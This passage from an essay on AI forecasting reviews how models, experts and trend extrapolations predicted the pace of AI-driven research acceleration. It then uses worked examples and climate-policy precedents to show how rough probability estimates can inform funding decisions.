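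METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not settle how much AI contributed.

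METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not compute for experiments. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast. It also cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times faster, far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

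The OpenAI survey probably understates the total effect, since it compares new AI with slightly older AI rather than with no AI. But it is a useful check on the polls, in which staff chose a multiple by adding an emoji to a Slack message. The evidence for faster progress at Anthropic is fairly good, but the evidence for how much of it comes from AI is weaker and depends largely on trusting METR.

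### What the AI Futures Model had expected

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This roughly matches crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 times or more in November 2026 was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs.

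How much this should lower a reader's trust in the model depends on how much the reader trusts the measurement. Suppose a reader gives the model a 50% chance of being sound, and would put the chance of such an acceleration at 20% if the model were unsound. If the reader is certain the acceleration happened, the chance that the model is sound falls from 50% to 17%. If there was a 20% chance that METR would report such a figure when the true figure was lower, it falls only to 39%.

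The earlier grading showed no sign of this miss. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's contribution to research was behind AI 2027's schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. By November, the group thought the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. A reader who had taken 65% as a general speed for AI progress would have been badly wrong about this acceleration, which drives the rest of the forecast.

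Informed experts did no better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks outsiders should have believed what the companies were already saying. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's assessment.

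### Why the forecasters added cruder methods

Lifland and colleagues examined their model's parameters and structure to find out why it had failed, but reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime, they kept the equations and discarded every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining runs gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, which would fully automate AI research. When they also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later, because this implied slower growth between May and November.

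Keeping only the runs that match November's figure can correct the model's parameters, but it can't fix errors in the equations. The surviving runs come from a part of the distribution the forecasters had thought very unlikely. If the model failed because it lacked some mechanism, those runs match the figure for the wrong reason and may soon go wrong again. The forecasters therefore had good reason to compare the filtered model with simpler methods, most of which leave out the feedback from automation.

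| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming AI software can sustain its own acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
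| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, and all the forecasters now expect the milestone that year unless someone deliberately slows development. But the methods share much of their data, and several use Anthropic's index, its staff's reports or its own figures on automation. If Anthropic is unusual or its figures are inflated, several rows are wrong for the same reason. The simple methods also don't show what happens after AI has automated research, so the forecasters still needed the full model for that.

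That limits what the November evidence can support. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI research may soon be automated, but think progress in other fields will depend on data that AI companies can't collect quickly. METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a slightly under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and worries that some people who revised their views too late are now overreacting.

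### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute has the best resolved data on expert judgment. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on geopolitical questions, and 80 specialists forecast many developments, including AI's performance on four tests. The institute scored the early results in 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual AI outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%.

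The superforecasters' 2.3% was about as far off as the AI Futures Model's 4%, although they were forecasting three years ahead and the model three months. The specialists did better, but still thought the outcomes unlikely. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on these short-term questions and concern about human extinction, so the results don't support either side of the argument about extinction risk.

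The institute's later panel, LEAP, made similar mistakes. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% by the same date on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was also well above average, and AI reached 53% a year early.

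Forecasts about the economy were better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate, AI experts as better, and company leaders as slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, events that the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. This ranking deserves only moderate weight, because it comes from one panellist's selection of questions and covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favours forecasters who always expect rapid progress.

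### How wording changes the expert view

Surveys of AI researchers also give very different answers depending on the question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked others about every occupation instead of every task, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

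An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every job, and the forecast dates for the two should be close. Yet the difference in wording moved the forecast by 69 years, far more than any revision the AI Futures forecasters have made. Anyone relying on expert judgment instead of a toy model therefore has to choose which question to use, and could justify almost any policy through that choice.

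AI researchers have also missed developments in their own field. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

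### METR's trend since 2025

Trend extrapolation did well if the forecaster chose the right trend. AI's time horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach three hours in April 2027. A doubling time of 4.5 months, closer to the pace since 2024, gives July 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis of METR's updated data, puts recent growth at tenfold a year. That rate gives April 2026, the month in which AI reached three hours.

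The panel's typical forecast of three hours by the end of 2026 falls between the long-run trend and the faster ones. Todd says many of his own early forecasts were halfway between the two, because it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. That was sensible in early 2025. The experts' error therefore came largely from the choice between two trend lines, and someone who had extrapolated the long-run trend would have done worse than they did.

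The data alone didn't show which trend line to use. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent growth came from using more compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that use can't keep rising so quickly once it takes up much of a company's compute. By October, Todd saw no return to the slower trend. But the explanation for the growth is a small model, and someone who extrapolates a trend without such a model has no warning of when the trend will end.

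METR's test may also be running out of hard tasks. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated that Anthropic's Mythos would succeed half the time on tasks of about 40 hours, while the longest task in the test took 30. The essay also used Mythos's score on Anthropic's index to predict an 80% horizon of around six hours. That was apparently too high, since in October Todd still described six hours as on track for the end of the year.

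The largest doubt is whether the trend measures useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI performs on research tasks inside companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in the data for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. AI 2027's predictions were more than 110 times as long for both.

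If real work lagged behind the benchmark by a fixed amount, forecasts based on the benchmark would only need to be pushed back. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, so the delay is growing. Staff may be giving AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a benchmark trend can continue exactly as predicted and still be a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

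### Forecasters who read one another

Models, experts and trends overlap a great deal as sources, although these comparisons treat them as separate. METR's trend was the main input to the AI Futures Model until August. Kokotajlo used Anthropic surveys that implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months for coding uplift, but he estimated five months because he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. In April the group also gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automation sooner than the group did.

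One estimate can spread widely this way. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought AI was making Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, rather than the 4 times they reported. AI Futures told Todd it had a similar estimate, and Todd relied on both to conclude that AI was probably not yet causing a large acceleration. Kokotajlo later used a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt to set his own. If Greenblatt's estimate was too low, the others were too, and their agreement added little evidence.

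Shared errors also make the sample smaller than it looks. If five forecasts each had an independent 50% chance of being too slow, all five would be too slow about 3% of the time. If each still had a 50% chance but all depended on whether the post-2024 trend continued, all five would be too slow half the time. Most of the resolved forecasts about AI capabilities since 2025 depend on whether that trend continued, so they are closer to a single test than to dozens.

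The record also can't show how experts would do without models. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, after METR had published its trend and AI 2027 had reached a large audience. Participants in the 2022 tournament could have read Cotra's report. When a panel outperforms a model, some panellists may have learned from the model and corrected its obvious faults, which would be a good use of it.

### Game theorists and real conflicts

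Race models have no comparable record, because they are meant to forecast choices rather than dates. Choices may be harder to forecast. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical forecasts mostly held up, including those about the rise of chatbots and AI agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly did not.

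In the closest test of game theory, forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people descriptions of real conflicts and asked them to choose the most likely decision from a list. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reports 99 forecasts from 21 game theorists on six conflicts. The game theorists were more accurate than students who used only their own judgment, but less accurate than students who acted out the conflict in assigned roles.

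The game theorists' advantage over unaided students came from a single conflict. *Role Play Works*, a reprint of Green's later paper, reports that in the other five, where the parties interacted, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and the students 27%. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts.

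| Method | Forecasts | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgment | 357 | 32% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

Someone picking at random from three options would be right 33% of the time. If every forecast were independent, the gap between game theorists and role-players would be nearly five standard errors, far too large for chance. But the study had only eight conflicts and 23 game theorists, and people who read the same description often make the same mistake. The result needs repeating on more conflicts before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

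Green tested game theorists rather than particular models. Participants could reason however they liked, and few would have had time to build and solve a game for each conflict. Green also asked them to predict specific decisions, whereas a race model usually supports a claim about direction, such as whether being slow to notice that a rival has stopped makes restraint harder. A model could be right about that without helping to predict what Anthropic or the Chinese government will do next month. The study is therefore a reason to give race models little weight as predictions of particular decisions, and it fits Rubinstein's doubt that game theorists give better strategic advice than other clever people.

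Role-playing may have worked better because each participant had to respond to what the others did, including offers, threats and misunderstandings that nobody would have written into a payoff table. Researchers could use the same kind of exercise to study how companies would react to a proposed pause, with participants playing executives, officials and investors. They would have to handle secrecy more carefully than Green did, since executives in a real race know things about their own AI that no role description could include.

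## When a rough number improves a decision

AI forecasts have often missed by years, but a poor forecast can still be good enough for a particular choice. For example, the adviser choosing between lobbying and building expertise only needed to know whether the chance of early AI was above 31%. Funders face a harder version of this choice because they are often unsure of the payoffs and can split their money or pay for better information first.

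### The break-even probability

Suppose a funder can support only one of two programmes, and plans for short and long AI timelines conflict. Programme A pays 10 if timelines are short and 2 if they are long, in some unit of good done. Programme B pays 3 and 6. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the expected payoffs are

A: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

B: 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p*.

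These are equal when *p* is 4/11, so A is better once the probability of short timelines passes 36%.

The funder starts at 20% and therefore prefers B, which is worth 5.4 against 3.6 for A. Then a model gives 60%. If the funder takes a weighted average of the two figures, the model changes the choice only if it gets more than 41% of the weight. Two advisers who would give the model 5% and 30% of the weight don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose B.

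A mistake about the weight also does little harm when the probability is near the threshold. A funder who gives the model a weight of 50% gets a probability of 40% and chooses A. If the right weight was 30%, the probability should have been 32%, and choosing A loses about 0.5 on a payoff of about 5.

Suppose A yields 39 instead of 10 if timelines are short, perhaps because it could prevent a catastrophe. The break-even probability falls to 4/(4 + 36), or 10%. The funder's starting belief and the model's estimate are both above that, so A is better however much weight the funder gives the model. In general, a model can change a choice between two options only if the break-even probability lies between the starting belief and the model's estimate.

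The payoffs are guesses too, and they can matter more than the forecast. If A's payoff in short timelines is 20, the break-even probability is 19% and the funder should choose A without consulting the model. If the payoff is 7, the break-even probability is 50% and the funder should choose A only if the model gets at least 75% of the weight. A funder who is unsure whether the payoff is 7 or 20 would probably learn more from studying programme A than from improving the forecast.

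### Splitting the budget

Most funders can support both programmes. Suppose returns diminish, with each programme's payoff proportional to the square root of its spending, so that a quarter of the budget achieves half the full payoff. If *a* and *b* are the expected payoffs from giving everything to A or to B, the best share for A is *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

| Weight on the model | Probability of short timelines | Better single programme | Best share for A |
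|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | B | 31% |
| 0.2 | 28% | B | 40% |
| 0.5 | 40% | A | 54% |
| 1 | 60% | A | 72% |

Every change in the model's weight now moves some money, but errors reduce the payoff less. A funder who ignores the model and gives A 31% loses less than 3% of the achievable payoff if the right probability was 40%, and about 9% if it was 60%. Someone who had to pick one programme and picked B when the right probability was 60% would lose 38%. How much weight a model gets therefore matters more to a person choosing a career than to a foundation that makes dozens of grants.

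### Paying for a measurement first

The funder could also pay for better information before choosing. At a starting belief of 20%, a funder who knew the truth would choose A a fifth of the time and B otherwise, for an average payoff of 6.8. That is 1.4 more than always choosing B, so no study of timelines is worth more than 1.4 to this funder.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose one correctly identifies short or long timelines with probability *q*. When its result is "short", the funder switches to A, which gains 7 if the result is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. The study is worth

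0.2 × *q* × 7 − 0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4.6*q* − 3.2.

The study is worth 0.94 if it is right 90% of the time, 0.48 at 80% and 0.02 at 70%. Just below 70% it is worthless, because neither result would justify a change of plan. But the 70% study is worth about 1.0 to a funder who starts at the break-even probability of 36%, because that funder has no strong reason to prefer either programme.

Waiting for the results also reduces the study's value. If the study takes a year and the delay lowers A's payoff in short timelines from 10 to 8, the value of the 80% study falls from 0.48 to 0.16. If the payoff falls to 7, the study is worth nothing, even if it is free.

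Information can be valuable even when a particular model is not. When A yields 39, a model's estimate of 60% doesn't change the funder's choice, but knowing the truth is worth 3.2 because it would show the funder when to avoid A. In that case, a study is useful only if it could bring the probability below 10%.

### Averaging several models

A funder with several conflicting models can average them. The US government did this to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. It used integrated assessment models, which link economic activity to emissions, emissions to temperature, and temperature to economic damage. Metcalf and Stock describe the procedure in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017). Officials ran three models on five scenarios, with 10,000 random draws for each combination, and pooled all 150,000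 results with equal weight. They repeated this for three discount rates, which set how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. In the 2016 update, the average for emissions in 2020 was $12 a ton at a discount rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%.

Equal weights are easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but choosing them is still a judgment. One of the three models produced considerably lower damage estimates than the others, and Metcalf and Stock question whether all three were equally credible. Bayesian model averaging is less arbitrary because it multiplies each model's starting weight by the probability the model assigned to what later happened. Weather forecasters can use this rule because they see new outcomes every day, but modellers of an intelligence explosion have almost none, so their starting weights would largely determine the answer.

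Averaging doesn't remove the errors that models share, which is why the agreement between AI Futures' three methods added little. If each of *n* models has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If three models are each off by 20 percentage points, their average is off by 11.5 points when the errors are independent and by 18.6 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, adding more models of the same kind would not bring the average's error below 17.9 points.

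Central banks met this problem in 2025. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes climate scenarios for its members. Its latest long-term set took its estimates of lasting damage from warming from a single 2024 *Nature* paper. Critics found that the paper's results depended heavily on data from Uzbekistan, some of it inaccurate, and that the paper may have understated its uncertainty. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports that corrections showed a smaller economic impact and that the researchers retracted the paper that December. A bank could not have found the error by comparing damage estimates across the scenarios, because every scenario used the same damage function. NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind, and noted that the scenarios were never forecasts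 and that results without these damage estimates were unaffected.

### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky proposed a less formal way to limit the influence of doubtful models in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker puts a best guess for every factor into one model and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which option each one supports, and limits the influence of the less certain ones, however large the numbers they produce.

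Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, once for optimism and once for doubts about the organisation, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which divides it by 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is easy to reach by counting all the people who might one day live in space. The cluster thinker treats the calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but chooses the vaccine charity because expert opinion, the strength of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour it.

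Long chains of reasoning are especially vulnerable to a single bad guess. Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death, which depends on ten propositions all being true. Hanson gives each a probability of 50% to 80%, so the probability of all ten is between 0.1% and 11%. If the right probability for one proposition was one in 100,000 and he gave it 50%, the final estimate is 50,000 times too high.

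Cluster thinking is hard to check because there is no rule for what counts as a separate perspective. Someone who lists "academics" and "professional forecasters" instead of "experts" may double the weight of expert opinion without noticing. Cluster thinking also favours whatever seems normal. Karnofsky admits that he first resisted several ideas because they looked like naive chains of logic, though they later seemed extremely important. Anyone who used cluster thinking in 2022 to predict AI's mathematical ability would have found that superforecasters, specialists and ordinary expectations all pointed to slow progress, but progress was faster than any of them suggested.

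Karnofsky therefore recommends sequence thinking for finding and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice. This is close to the hypothesis-only view of toy models, except that the model still has a limited influence on the decision. Karnofsky also lets a careful calculation dominate when someone has studied its inputs so thoroughly that further work would be unlikely to change them, a condition that few models of AI timelines meet.

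### Robust decision making

titotal's call for plans that survive extreme uncertainty has a formal counterpart in robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, developed from the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were working separately on climate change and on the move of eastern European countries to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could inform policy. They looked for options that would do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever the future brought.

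An analyst first lists the options and a wide range of plausible futures, then uses a computer to test every option in every future. The results show the conditions under which each option fails. The analyst then revises the options to deal with those failures, often by adding a signal that would trigger a change of course. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today suit our long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring. People who disagree about how likely each future is may still agree on an action.

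One way to compare options is by regret, the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff possible in that future. With the square-root returns used above, the funder's choices look like this:

| Plan | Payoff if short | Payoff if long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 10 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Everything to B | 3 | 6 | 7.4 |
| 57% to A, 43% to B | 9.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

The split does nearly as well as possible in both futures, so the funder can adopt it without estimating any probability. A toy model of timelines adds little to this decision.

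The split works only because returns diminish. Suppose each programme needs a minimum size to be effective, so that half the money achieves only a quarter of the payoff. An even split then yields a payoff of 3.25 if timelines are short and 2 if they are long, which is no better than A in either case. Between A and B, A has the smaller maximum regret (4 compared with 7), but B has the better worst case (3 compared with 2). Minimizing maximum regret and maximizing the worst case are both sensible ways to choose without probabilities, but here they lead to opposite choices, so the funder needs a rough probability after all.

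The method also depends on which futures the analyst includes. Someone who leaves out short timelines as implausible will find that B is robust, but calling them implausible is itself a rough probability estimate. Thousands of runs can also share the same mistake. If every run assumes that programme A helps in short timelines, none will show that A's lobbying might provoke a backlash and make matters worse.

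Robust decision making takes much more work than a single forecast, since analysts must build the futures and decision-makers must discuss the results. It makes most sense for large choices that can be revised later. A plan that starts with B and switches to A once measured AI progress passes some rate is useful only if A can still work by then.

### The dispute over climate models

Economists have disputed the use of rough numbers in climate policy for much longer than AI strategists have disputed toy models. In *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013), MIT economist Robert Pindyck asked what integrated assessment models tell us about climate policy and answered "Very little." *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) gives his case more fully.

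Pindyck's first complaint is that modellers can get almost any result by choosing the discount rate. Damage of $100 that occurs in a century is worth $37 today at a rate of 1%, $5 at 3% and 76 cents at 5%. William Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and put the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern used a low one and reached conclusions consistent with a cost of more than $200. Pindyck argues that anyone who has settled on a discount rate hardly needs the model.

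He also objects that the damage function, which converts warming into lost output, has no basis in theory or data. One widely used version makes damage depend on the square of the temperature rise. If such a function gives a 3% loss of GDP at 3°C of warming, it gives an 11% loss at 6°C. A function that uses the cube and agrees at 3°C gives a 20% loss at 6°C. Data from mild warming can't show which is right, but Pindyck thinks severe warming should drive policy. He also doesn't think that drawing parameters at random, as the AI 2027 model does, can make up for an invented equation.

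Metcalf and Stock agree that much is uncertain but reject the conclusion. They cite John Weyant's argument that most of the uncertainty comes from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge, which would remain if everyone stopped using the models. They add that research on damages is improving, and that a regulator who refuses to use a number has in effect used zero. A US appeals court made the same point in 2008. The highway safety agency had left the benefit of lower carbon emissions out of its 2006 fuel-economy rule because estimates varied too much, and the court rejected the omission, finding that the value was "certainly not zero".

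Pindyck's alternative is another simple model. He would ask experts how likely various large losses of GDP are and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them, then divide the present value of the avoided losses by the emissions cut. In one illustration, losses of 10%, 30% and 50% in fifty years have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, for an expected loss of 7.5% of GDP. He prefers this to a large model because everyone can see the guesses. His criticism therefore counts less against a toy model with five visible assumptions than against a large one with hundreds of hidden ones.

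*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) used this method to survey several hundred experts. Most of their answers implied a social cost of carbon between $80 and $300 a ton, compared with the government's figure of about $40. The average was $300 or more for climate scientists and about $170 for economists. The answers varied so much that Pindyck declined to give a single estimate. Metcalf and Stock had already objected that many such experts learned what they know from the models, and that officials tend to fill expert panels with a balance of political views.

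Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Consider a regulation that costs $30 for every ton of carbon dioxide it prevents and has no other benefits. It passes a cost-benefit test at the government's estimates of $42 and $62 but fails at $12, so the discount rate determines whether it passes. The discount rate makes no difference to a regulation that costs $5 a ton, which passes at all three estimates, or to one that costs $200, which fails at all three. Metcalf and Stock knew of no major regulation for which the social cost of carbon had been the deciding factor. But the estimate sets the rate of a carbon tax, so every dollar of error changes what people pay.

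US governments have since used very different numbers. Lisa Friedman reports a figure of $42 a ton under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. In May 2025, Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* not to put a dollar value on emissions at all, because the uncertainties were "too great", and warned that highly uncertain figures would mislead the public when compared with more concrete costs. Pindyck had made a similar complaint about false precision, but his survey pointed to a higher value than the government's. Leaving the harm out amounts to valuing it at zero, which the appeals court had rejected in 2008.
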